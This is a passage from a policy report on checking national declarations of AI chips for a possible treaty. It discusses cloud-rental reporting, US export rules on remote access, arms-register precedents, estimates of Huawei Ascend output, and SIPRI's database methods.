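Companies would object to this level of detail. A cloud provider's orders show how much capacity it will have next year, and a rival that knew this could adjust its prices or buy up the remaining supply. Chipmakers also guard customer data, and TSMC withheld it even from the American government in 2021.

Their worry about leaks is reasonable. The licensing records published in November 2026 named buyers and quantities, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The companies had given that information to a government department in a licence application, and a politician published it within the year. Lau and colleagues describe the public argument that followed as part of a larger fight over export policy. Sellers and buyers would expect similar attention if a treaty body's files leaked.

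The reports could go to a neutral body instead of a government. Its staff would do the calculation and tell the parties only the result, such as a discrepancy of 6,000 chips in a particular country. The International Atomic Energy Agency does roughly this with the nuclear material accounts that states send it, which it keeps confidential. But both the United States and China would have to trust the neutral body's staff, and its files would be an obvious target for spies.

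Another reply is to report only country totals. If twelve companies sold chips to buyers in Malaysia, the published total would reveal little about any one sale. Totals give less protection in a country with few buyers. If one cloud company buys nearly all the chips, the national total roughly reveals how many that company bought. National statistics offices usually withhold such figures, but an agreement that did the same could not check those countries' declarations.

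Country totals also make it harder to explain a discrepancy. With only the invented country's totals, officials would know that 6,000 chips were missing, but not whether to ask the cloud company, the university or the reseller. The neutral body could therefore collect totals routinely and ask sellers for records of individual deliveries only when a total failed to match. To stop sellers from editing those records in the meantime, it could have them submit a cryptographic fingerprint of each record at the time of sale. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the delivery, but it no longer matches the record if anyone changes it.

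Keeping the sellers' figures confidential would also strengthen the check by preventing governments from copying them. If Malaysia's government obtained the list of buyers it asked Nvidia for, it could regulate its data centers better. But if it then copied the list into a compute declaration, the two reports would agree because they came from the same source. A treaty could let governments see the sellers' records only after filing their own declarations.

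## Cloud providers' reports on foreign customers

Sales records can show which country a chip went to, but not who uses it. A state's declaration of the chips on its territory would also leave out the computing power that its companies rent abroad, which they can use to train models. Cloud providers could report this computing power because they bill for it.

### Chips by location and by user

Suppose country A hosts 100,000 AI chips, and its cloud providers rent 40,000 of them to companies based in country B. Country B hosts another 20,000 chips, which its own companies use.

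| Country | Chips on its territory | Chips its companies use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 120,000 |

A has five times as many chips on its territory as B, but the two countries' companies use the same number. If an agreement limited B to 50,000 chips on its territory, B would be well within the limit even though its companies used 60,000.

Both columns add up to 120,000 because each chip has one location and, if none are idle, one user. But if A declares the chips it hosts and B declares all the chips its companies use, the sum is 160,000, which counts the 40,000 rented chips twice. To avoid this, B would have to declare its 20,000 chips at home separately from the 40,000 abroad. Leased weapons would cause the same error if both the lender and the borrower listed them as holdings.

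Rentals also change much faster than ownership. Providers usually measure them in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use. If B's companies rented 80,000 chips for half of a quarter and none for the rest, they would use as many chip-hours as if they had rented 40,000 throughout. A report would therefore need both the average number of chips, which measures total computing, and the peak, which affects how quickly a company could train a model.

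The agreement would also have to define which companies belong to B. Suppose that a subsidiary in country C, with a parent company in B, rents 15,000 of the 40,000 chips. B's companies then use 25,000 chips in A if customers are counted by address, and 40,000 if they are counted by the location of the parent. American export rules are based on the headquarters of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. A company can't avoid that test just by opening a foreign office, but the provider has to find out who owns each customer.

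### What a cloud provider knows

| Subject | What the provider's records show | What they may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address and payment account | The ultimate owner, if the customer is a shell company |
| Amount | Chip model, number of chips, site and hours | The same customer's rentals from other providers |
| Resale | The total that a reseller rents | The reseller's own customers |
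| Network | The internet addresses that connect, and the volume of data | The location of a user who connects through a relay in another country |
| Purpose | The pattern of use, such as thousands of chips working together for weeks | Which model the customer is training, and what for |

The billing records are probably the most reliable of these. The provider needs them to be paid, and a customer would complain about an inflated bill. Identity records are less reliable, because a provider has little commercial reason to investigate a customer that pays on time.

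Resale can cause providers' reports to list computing power under the wrong country. Suppose a provider in country A rents 40,000 chips to a company in C, which then rents 30,000 of them to companies in B. The provider would honestly report all 40,000 under C. Only the reseller could report B's share, just as only the distributor in the server trade knew where its customers were.

A provider can reasonably guess what a customer is using chips for from chip activity and network traffic. Training tends to keep a large group of chips busy for long periods, with heavy traffic between servers, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with its users' activity. But many kinds of scientific computing also keep large groups of chips busy. To confirm its guess, the provider would have to look at the customer's programs and data, which customers often encrypt and pay the provider to keep private.

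### The American proposal of January 2024

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because hackers had been renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers that trained powerful AI models. BIS combined the two requirements in a rule it proposed in January 2024.

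Under the proposal, American providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and identified its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. Each year the providers would have certified to BIS that they had a program for these checks, but kept the customer records themselves. BIS would have received reports only on customers whose rentals could be used to train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks.

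Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. His 2021 order remained, but BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule on customer identification. The proposed rule would have created customer files that investigators could request, including files on foreign companies that rented chips inside the United States, but it would not have produced country totals.

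### Approved data centers

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centers apply for advance approval, called validated end-user status, so that suppliers could send them advanced chips without a separate licence for each sale. In return, BIS required inventory reports twice a year. These were close to a compute declaration for the approved sites, except that companies submitted them to a foreign government.

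In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a status to the program for companies that operate in many countries. The conditions, which were still in BIS regulations in August 2026, required a company to give 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries under its approval or built a data center in a country it had not already named. Some companies could also place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries. These conditions applied to the location of the chips, so a company could meet the 25 percent limit while renting most of its chips to customers outside those countries.

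BIS never enforced the framework, and in November 2026 it abolished the data center status. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the older validated end-user program for other goods remains.

### The Remote Access Security Act

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and for years BIS advised companies that renting out computing power was none of these. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the advice that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

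So a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control such rentals. BIS had argued for the bill, and the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS had the authority to do everything it did next without Congress.

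### The Commerce rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip sales by renting computing power.

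The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the American tariff on chips also uses. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or four of the GB300 racks described earlier would exceed it. The count includes linked data centers, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's work among several connected buildings.

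If country A were Malaysia and B were China, the 40,000 rented chips would need a licence. At 15,832 units per H100, they would total 633 million units, about 53 times the threshold. An older control from 2023 might not have covered them. Its text in the BIS regulations gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider buying chips for a data center in another country. BIS now says the control also covered data centers whose main remote user was Chinese, meaning a user with more than half of the computing power. If the 100,000 chips in the example were all in one data center, the Chinese customers' share would be 40 percent, below that level.

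Several parties have duties under the new rule:

- Before a sale, the seller of the chips or servers must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners control them. If the data center refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
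- After a sale, the data center's owner or operator must get a licence if it starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold. Data centers that already did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.
- Sellers who use the exemption for American companies in the five countries where chips now need a licence, such as Malaysia, must report each month to BIS.

The monthly reports are the closest equivalent in American law to the supplier-side report a treaty would need. According to the National Law Review, each must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Combining the reports with the licence records, which omit these chips, would give BIS a fuller figure for deliveries to the five countries.

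Data centers report much less about their users. They must check their customers and share information about those checks, but the rule does not seem to require a regular report of how many chips each country's companies rent. BIS will see large Chinese rentals in licence applications, but it would see nothing if country B were Japan. It would also see nothing under this rule if a Chinese company rented the chips in Texas, because the rule applies to chips sent abroad and, according to the National Law Review, a chip in an American data center has not been exported. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered the customer in Texas.

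A restricted company could also spread its work across several providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, it would have 7,000 chips, but the number from each provider would be below the threshold, and no provider would know about the other nine. An office that received reports from all ten could add up the rentals if the customer used the same name each time or the providers had traced its owners.

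The threshold does not account for how long a customer uses the chips. A customer using 750 H100s for a year consumes about 6.6 million chip-hours without reaching it, while one using 5,000 H100s for a week exceeds it with only 840,000. The threshold therefore better indicates how quickly a customer could train a model than how much computing it has used.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's note, notes that the rule also covers customers that train or supply models for a restricted company. Without this provision, a firm in Singapore could rent the chips, train a model and deliver it to a Chinese client. But the provision also makes the user harder to define, because both the Singapore firm and its client could count as the user. A treaty would have to choose one to avoid counting the chips twice.

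### Duties outside the United States

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to check users' real identities before providing many online services, so Chinese cloud companies should already have much of the information needed for a report. But the law serves domestic policing and does not provide for sharing that information with other states.

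In the European Union, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, must report their energy use and other technical data each year. The reports do not include customers' names or the number of AI chips at the site. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. This notice comes from the customer's side, and a cloud provider's record of the same training run could serve as the mirror report, but the act does not require the provider to send one.

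Malaysia may collect the most relevant data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their imports of graphics chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would help Malaysia fill in the first column of the table for chips on its territory, but it would need to ask about customers to fill in the second.

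### How the reports would check a declaration

The hours that providers bill put a lower limit on the number of chips they have, even if their reports omit customers' names. A quarter of 91 days has 2,184 hours, so 60,000 chips can supply at most about 131 million chip-hours. If country A declared 60,000 chips in its commercial cloud data centers and the providers there had billed 150 million chip-hours, they must have used at least about 68,700 chips, 8,700 more than A declared. The calculation works only if providers report hours on physical chips, since some let several customers share one chip. Billing for only 100 million hours would not show that A had fewer chips than it declared, because some could have been idle or working for the providers themselves.

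The reports on foreign customers would mainly check the second column. A's providers would report how many chips they rented to companies from B, and B would declare how many its companies rented in A. These two figures are true mirror reports, because one comes from the providers and the other from the customers' government.

| Result of the comparison | Possible reasons | State that should answer first |
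|---|---|---|
| Providers' sites in A hold more chips than A declared | A missed or hid some chips | A |
| Providers report 40,000 chips rented to B's companies, and B declares 25,000 | B doesn't know about some rentals or is hiding them, or the two sides classify a subsidiary differently | B |
| Providers report 25,000, and B declares 40,000 | A provider left out some customers, or B's companies rented through a reseller in C | A, then C |
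| Both report 40,000 | The rentals probably took place | None |

The state that can demand the missing records should answer first. A can inspect data centers on its territory and require providers there to open their accounts. B has no such power in A, but it can ask its own companies for their invoices and contracts. A difference of 15,000 in the second row might disappear once B traced the subsidiary in C to its parent.

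Responsibility is less clear if the provider is headquartered in a third country. If an American company runs the data center in A, both A and the United States could order it to produce records, and each might leave the job to the other. The agreement could make A responsible for the chips and the provider's home state responsible for the accuracy of the provider's report.

The November rule is stricter with host states. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports, tightening licence requirements or blacklisting the companies involved. The threat gives a government like Malaysia's a reason to investigate a discrepancy, but it applies only to countries the United States can pressure, and no other state can invoke it against the United States.

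If the providers' reports matched B's declaration, they would confirm how much computing power B's companies had rented, but not what they used it for. The reports would also not cover rentals in states that had not joined. A compute declaration that listed rentals by host country would at least show which states' providers had not confirmed them.

### Objections to customer reports

Cloud customers have good reasons to want privacy. A drug company's rentals might reveal that it had started a large research project, and an AI developer's might reveal when to expect its next model. The reports can exclude nearly everyone, however. At $2 per chip-hour, a price chosen for illustration, 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, so a threshold like the American one would leave out individuals, most universities and most businesses. The provider would also need to report only the customer's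 identity and the amount rented, not its data. But the few customers above the threshold have the most to hide from competitors, and they would have to trust whoever received the reports.

The American rule is not a good model in this respect because a data center has to give information about its customer checks to the company selling it chips or servers, which may also supply the data center's competitors. A neutral body could instead receive customer names directly and tell suppliers only whether the data center had passed.

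Customers might also move to providers in countries outside the agreement. If B's companies moved all their 40,000 rentals from A to a country that had not joined, the reports from A would correctly show zero and B could declare zero. Because few companies make advanced chips, sellers can in principle prevent much of this by refusing to supply data centers that do not report. Under the November rule, American controls on chip sales already depend on who the data center's customers are, wherever the data center is.

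Sellers have less control over chips they have already delivered. The data center may need new hardware, software updates or repairs, but it could keep running its existing chips for several years. It could also buy chips from Huawei, which would not be bound by an American rule. Reports from the participating countries could still reveal a sudden fall in rentals by B's companies, and inspectors could ask where the work had gone.

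The check is weakest when the declaring state owns the provider. Suppose A's government uses 20,000 chips at a state-owned cloud company for secret military work, leaves them out of its declaration and tells the company to do the same. The two reports would match because the government dictated both. Foreign customers could not expose the omission, since none of them rent those chips. A private company operating in A may also obey such an order if it depends on the government for its licence or electricity.

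When a state-owned provider has foreign customers, their governments can still check part of its report. If companies in country B hold invoices for 40,000 chips and country A's provider reports renting them only 25,000, B can show the difference without A's help. B has little reason to do so if both governments want to hide the rentals. For chips that a state uses itself, inspectors would have to rely on sellers' delivery records or on evidence that the government does not control.

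## Why sales records do not check the states that make the chips

Sellers' records are a useful check on a country that buys its AI chips abroad, because its government has no power over the seller. They are a much weaker check on a country that makes its own, because a domestic chipmaker, like a state-owned cloud company, may repeat its government's false figure.

### What a mirror report needs

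A mirror report can expose a false declaration if a second party took part in the transfer, kept its own records and has no reason to go along with the falsehood. A sale by Nvidia to a data center in Malaysia normally meets these conditions. Malaysia's government might want to leave 20,000 chips out of its declaration, but Nvidia's invoice is in California, where Malaysia cannot order anyone to change it.

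Suppose Huawei designs 20,000 chips, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes them in Shanghai, and a data center elsewhere in China installs them. There is no importer, so no foreign customs office has a record of the chips. Huawei and SMIC have records, but both answer to the government whose declaration those records are supposed to check. If Beijing left the chips out of its declaration and told both companies to leave them out of their records, all the reports would agree.

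Sales records are also an imperfect check on the United States. At $30,000 each, 20,000 chips would bring Nvidia $600 million, which a listed company could not easily hide from its auditors. But company accounts show revenue, not where the chips are. If the American government classified the purchase, Nvidia could record the revenue in its accounts and still omit the data center from its report to a treaty body.

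### Weapons from a country's own factories

The UN Register has always asked states to report their arms imports but only invited them to report weapons from their own factories. The General Assembly meant the invitation to last only until it widened the Register. According to UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), every expert group since 1994 has considered giving domestic production a higher status. The only change came in 2022, when a group offered a standard form to states that choose to report their domestic production.

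Few states report the arms they buy from their own industries. *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman 2020) examined 43 returns for 2018 and found that nine gave data on home production. UNIDIR counted four such returns for 2021. Even Britain and Japan withheld the types and numbers of missiles they bought from their own industries in 2017.

The gap matters little for a country with no arms industry, since it imports nearly all its weapons and most large exporters report their sales. When a country makes its own weapons, there is no foreign seller to report them.

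Some weapons appear in neither kind of report. In 2014 India was the world's largest arms importer, and its return described many of its purchases in useful detail. But SIPRI found that it left out a substantial number of Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft, which Indian factories had assembled from kits or built under licence. India gave no data on home production either, so the Register had no Indian record of these weapons. Exporters usually leave out kits too, because parts for a tank do not count as a tank under the Register's definitions. Wezeman notes that some importers do list such weapons as home production. UNIDIR says more states are turning to licensed production, which would widen the gap.

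AI chips can also arrive as parts. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading model in 2025, combines dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found the 910C's dies came from TSMC and its memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. None of these companies had exported an AI chip to Huawei. A register of only finished chips would have omitted the 910C, much as the UN Register omitted India's tanks.

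### Transfers that both governments left out

Both states in a transfer may also fail to report it. Neither Russia nor Belarus reported their 2017 transfer of T-72B3 tanks, either to the UN Register or to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body that collects the same data. An agreement to hide the tanks would have achieved little, since their delivery was already public, and so was their use in an exercise a few months later. The two ministries may instead have made the same mistake.

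In 2014 the United States delivered five new P-8I patrol aircraft to India, and neither country listed them in its arms register return. The American return did include the anti-ship missiles for those aircraft. Nobody seems to have been hiding the deliveries, since other American government publications covered them. Match rates cannot show how common such cases are, because a transfer that both governments leave out does not count as a mismatch.

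Perfect agreement is not always reassuring either. Chalmers and Greene warned in 1997 that consistently perfect matches may come from collusion, and their warning would apply more strongly to a chipmaker and its own government. Honestly kept records normally differ slightly because of shipments in transit, warranty replacements and typing errors. If a country's declaration exactly matched its national chipmaker's report every quarter, other governments might reasonably suspect that one office had written both.

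### Four producing states

The strength of the check depends on how much of a country's chip supply comes from companies abroad.

| State | Outsiders with a record | What their records show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung | Dies and memory made for American designers | How many finished chips stayed in the country |
| Taiwan | Nvidia, AMD and TSMC's other foreign customers | Chips that each customer ordered and received | Chips that Taiwanese firms design for use at home |
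| South Korea | Foreign buyers of memory, and sellers of imported AI chips | Memory that left the country, and AI chips that arrived | Chips that Samsung might make for Korean users with its own memory |
| China | TSMC and Samsung for older parts, and foreign makers of chip machinery | Parts inside many Ascend chips made up to 2026 | Chips made from Chinese dies and memory |

To check the United States, officials would have to subtract other countries' declared deliveries from total sales, so any errors in those declarations would distort the result. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips in 2026. Suppose TSMC's records confirmed this total and other countries declared deliveries of 2.9 million. The remaining 3 million should be in the United States, apart from any still in transit. But if the other countries had missed 150,000 smuggled or misrecorded chips, the United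 States would appear to have hidden 150,000. If it really had hidden that many, it could blame errors in the other countries' declarations.

China might not accept even a careful subtraction. Most of what TSMC and the two Korean memory makers do is outside American jurisdiction, but the United States sells Taiwan its weapons, is allied with South Korea, and has direct authority over TSMC's factory in Arizona. A Chinese official could argue that these companies have a reason to agree with Washington.

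Leaving aside any diplomatic difficulties, Taiwan is the easiest of the four to check using records. TSMC makes chips mainly for foreign designers, who know how many they paid for. A Taiwanese company that designed its own AI chips for domestic use would probably still need foreign memory.

South Korea makes much of the world's HBM but imports most of its AI chips, so ordinary sales reports would cover most of those it holds. Samsung also makes processors to order, so a Korean company could obtain both the dies and the memory without importing either. Foreign buyers' records of HBM purchases would help to set an upper limit on the number of such chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026, so Nvidia's purchases would account for a large part of Korean output. Accounting for the rest would require other buyers' records.

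### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Without sales records from outside China, other governments would have to compare a Chinese declaration with estimates. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 800,000. Estimates for 2026 differ much more.

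| Estimate for 2026 | Chips | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 600,000 | 910Cs that Huawei planned to make |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascend models, with memory from every source |

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei itself expected to ship. Those chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Nvidia's 2026 output. But 880,000 is still more than four times the stock of 200,000 chips used in earlier examples, so a modest percentage error would be a large number of chips.

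The three estimates conflict less than they appear to because they count different things. Epoch AI attributes only 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips to Chinese HBM, which is close to the range Patel and colleagues gave. The two estimates don't independently confirm each other, though, because Epoch AI took its figures for the capacity of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, from SemiAnalysis, and the estimates assume different Ascend models with different amounts of memory.

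Outsiders can easily confuse dies with chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) relays Bloomberg's figure of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, which looks similar to Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips. But each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million dies. The remaining 400,000 dies would make 200,000 to 400,000 other chips, depending on the model, for a total of 800,000 to 1 million chips.

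The sources also disagree about past output. Bloomberg described 600,000 910C chips as roughly double the output expected for 2025, which implies about 300,000 that year. Patel and colleagues estimated 653,000. They also rejected a reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, without saying where it came from.

Cambricon, a Beijing company, also makes AI chips, like Huawei. TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that it aimed to ship about 500,000 of them in 2026. If China declared that its companies had made 1.5 million chips that year when they had made 2 million, none of these estimates would be precise enough to prove the declaration false.

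### Counting parts instead of chips

A possible remedy is to check the parts and machines that a producing state buys abroad. The foreign sellers keep their own records and do not answer to that state's government, so their reports would be independent, unlike a domestic chipmaker's.

Suppose that a chip needs *d* dies and *s* stacks of memory, and that a country has obtained *D* dies and *S* stacks. The number of chips it can make, *N*, cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

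*N* ≤ min(*D* / *d*, *S* / *s*)

Each 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM (*d* = 2, *s* = 8). According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and Chinese companies obtained about 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad. The dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for about 1.6 million, so the foreign parts limit production to 1.45 million. If a fifth of the chips failed during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, about 1.16 million would work.

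Inspectors could set an upper limit on the number of chips from a record of just one part. If they knew the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but not of dies, they could still say that China had enough for at most 1.6 million 910Cs. A record of the scarcest part is the most useful because it sets the lowest limit. Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the scarcest part was HBM, because SMIC could by then make more dies than Huawei had memory for.

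### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

American rules barred Huawei from having its AI chips made at TSMC. Despite this, Epoch AI reports, Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI calls a shell company. Manufacturers cut dies from wafers, which are silicon discs, and Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the dies it got this way.

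TSMC knew how many wafers it had made and who had paid for them. If it had reported these sales to a treaty body, other governments would have learned that a Chinese customer had received enough large dies for more than a million AI chips. They would have learned this without China's help, probably before Huawei had used most of the dies.

The same record would have listed the wrong buyer. This would have had little effect on China's total, because Sophgo is also Chinese, but if the intermediary had been in a third country, the dies would have counted towards that country's limit. The dies could also have passed as parts for another product, so a reporting form would have to require the size and performance of every large die, whatever its stated use.

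TSMC's records might still be incomplete. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei kept using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data center processors. Those are not AI chips, but if the claim is right, TSMC's customer checks had not stopped Huawei from ordering through shell companies.

Memory sales follow a similar pattern. Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced controls, and the date companies had to comply. Those sales were open, so Samsung could have reported them accurately. Later sales would have been harder to see. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips containing HBM that buyers could use. Epoch AI estimates this trade from unusual rises in the two companies' published revenue, but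 calls the estimate highly speculative.

Because of stockpiling and slow production, parts sold in one year can end up in chips made in a later year. The memory that Samsung sold in December 2024 went into chips that Huawei made in 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend chip at SMIC, compared with about three months at TSMC. Comparing this year's parts with this year's chips would therefore produce a gap even if every report were honest. China would also have to declare its unused dies and memory, and inspectors would apply the stock equation to parts as well as to chips.

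### Chips made without foreign parts

Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how much of it a foreign seller could confirm.

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips | Foreign seller with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | None |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Samsung and its distributors |
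| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | None |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | The original maker, but probably with the wrong buyer |

Sellers outside China would have some record of the memory in 510,000 chips, about a third of the total. Half of the chips use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for a stage of running AI models that does not need such fast memory, probably because HBM was scarce. A check on HBM would have the same weakness, since a country can get around it by designing chips that don't use HBM.

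Foreign records will cover even less in later years. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. It cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that by then Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, and no foreign company would have sold the dies or memory in them.

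Export controls speed up this loss of information. Once Samsung stops selling HBM to China, its sales records can no longer show how much China has. Any remaining sales go through smugglers, whose records are unlikely to be honest. A government that wants both to restrict China's chips and to count them therefore has two aims that partly conflict.

Chipmaking machines are the next step up the supply chain, and China still buys many of them abroad. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on such equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024. But sales records for these machines are a poor guide to the number of AI chips made, because the same machines make phone processors. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else, while Huawei's entire 2025 output needed about 1.5 million. A limit based on that capacity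 would be more than ten times the estimated output, so it could expose only a wildly inaccurate declaration.

Sales records for machines have other gaps. Japan and the Netherlands do not restrict re-exports as the United States does, so a seller can honestly record another country as a machine's destination and the machine can still end up in China. Chinese companies also stockpiled years' worth of equipment before controls took effect, and firms such as Naura now make some of this equipment in China. Public sales figures are also incomplete. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond stacked chips together, reported that China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, but EV Group, which makes a related machine, is private and publishes no sales figures. Epoch AI treats such sales as a noisy signal that can help show a new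 kind of factory is coming but can't be used to count its products.

### Whether buyers would accept the scheme

A chip register that relied on sellers' reports would check Malaysia's declaration far more strictly than China's or America's. Governments have complained about the same imbalance in the UN Register. In 2016 a United Nations expert group observed that states which make their own weapons do not have to be as open about what they acquire as states that depend on imports. It considered a proposal to request information about weapons acquired from domestic production on the same terms as information about imports. Wezeman and colleagues report that by the next review, in 2019, some states were calling the emphasis on transfers "inherently discriminatory". Neither group could agree on a change.

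Buyers have sometimes acted on objections to the Register's scope, as in the Arab boycott over its omission of weapons of mass destruction. Chalmers and Greene describe how Egypt, which had not reported since the Register's first year, raised the same objection in the 1997 review. The experts were close to agreeing to count smaller artillery, smaller warships and shorter-range missiles, but Egypt blocked the changes because the others would not add weapons of mass destruction. South Africa and others made a similar demand about light weapons.

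UNIDIR replies that equal treatment of imports and home production would help answer the complaint but would probably not bring in many more states, because many governments lack the staff and procedures to collect the data. An agreement in the Americas gives this some support. Since 2002 it has required its members to report the major weapons they acquire, whether imported or made at home. By 2020 it had 17 of a possible 35 members, the United States had not ratified it, and the public record showed no report of acquisitions since 2015.

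The reply is less convincing for AI chips. A country with 100,000 advanced chips probably has the staff to count them, since its companies track such expensive equipment. If its government refused to declare them, the reason would more likely be political. It would also have little chance of keeping them secret, because sellers would still report what they had delivered. The government might accept unequal rules in order to buy chips, or it might turn to Huawei, whose sales would be harder for others to see.

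Producing states could make the rules more equal by letting inspectors count chips at the factory, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Arms producers have accepted some openness before, when OSCE members, including Russia and the United States, agreed to privately exchange yearly data on some of their weapons holdings and purchases. Factory inspections would require much more openness. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to SMIC's and CXMT's plants, and the United States to TSMC's in Arizona. The inspectors would also see the production of chips unrelated to AI.

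## Independent databases as a third source

If a government and its own companies can give the same false figure, other governments need information that neither of them supplied. SIPRI has collected such information on arms transfers for decades, in a database that goes back to 1950. Research groups have recently begun to do the same for AI chips.

### How SIPRI counts arms transfers

The SIPRI Arms Transfers Database has one entry for each deal. According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, researchers enter a deal only if reliable information shows that the buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. They record the supplier, the buyer, the type of weapon, the numbers ordered and delivered, and the years. If weapons have clearly arrived but nobody can identify the supplier, researchers enter it as "unknown".

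All of SIPRI's sources are public. Its researchers most often use newspapers, government publications, the UN Register and military trade magazines such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*. They also use company reports, budgets, parliamentary records and blogs.

These sources often disagree or leave out the number of weapons. SIPRI's researchers then make "informed cautious estimates" and put uncertain figures in brackets. For engines and radars, they usually work out the number from the aircraft or ships that carry them. SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*, an appendix to its 2007 yearbook, warns that the estimates may well be too low. When new information appears, SIPRI corrects every affected year, so readers cannot combine figures from different editions.

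To add tanks to frigates, SIPRI uses its own unit, the trend-indicator value (TIV). Researchers start with weapons whose production cost they know and compare other weapons with them by size, performance, electronics and age. A used weapon counts for 40 percent of a new one, or 66 percent if the supplier has substantially refurbished it. SIPRI gives these examples for 2021:

| Delivery | TIV per item (millions) | Total TIV (millions) |
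|---|---|---|
| 6 new Rafale combat aircraft, France to Qatar | 55 | 330 |
| 50 used Centauro armoured vehicles, Italy to Jordan | 0.9 | 45 |
| 200 D-30 aircraft engines, Russia to China | 3 | 600 |
| 2 F-35A combat aircraft, made in Italy under an American licence | 55 | 110 |

The TIV measures military resources, not money, so a gift counts as much as a sale. Like the H100-equivalent, it reduces different products to one number, which loses information. Nvidia's H20, for example, has little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that the H20 therefore runs finished AI models better than its H100-equivalent suggests.

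SIPRI's entries differ from the UN Register's in several ways:

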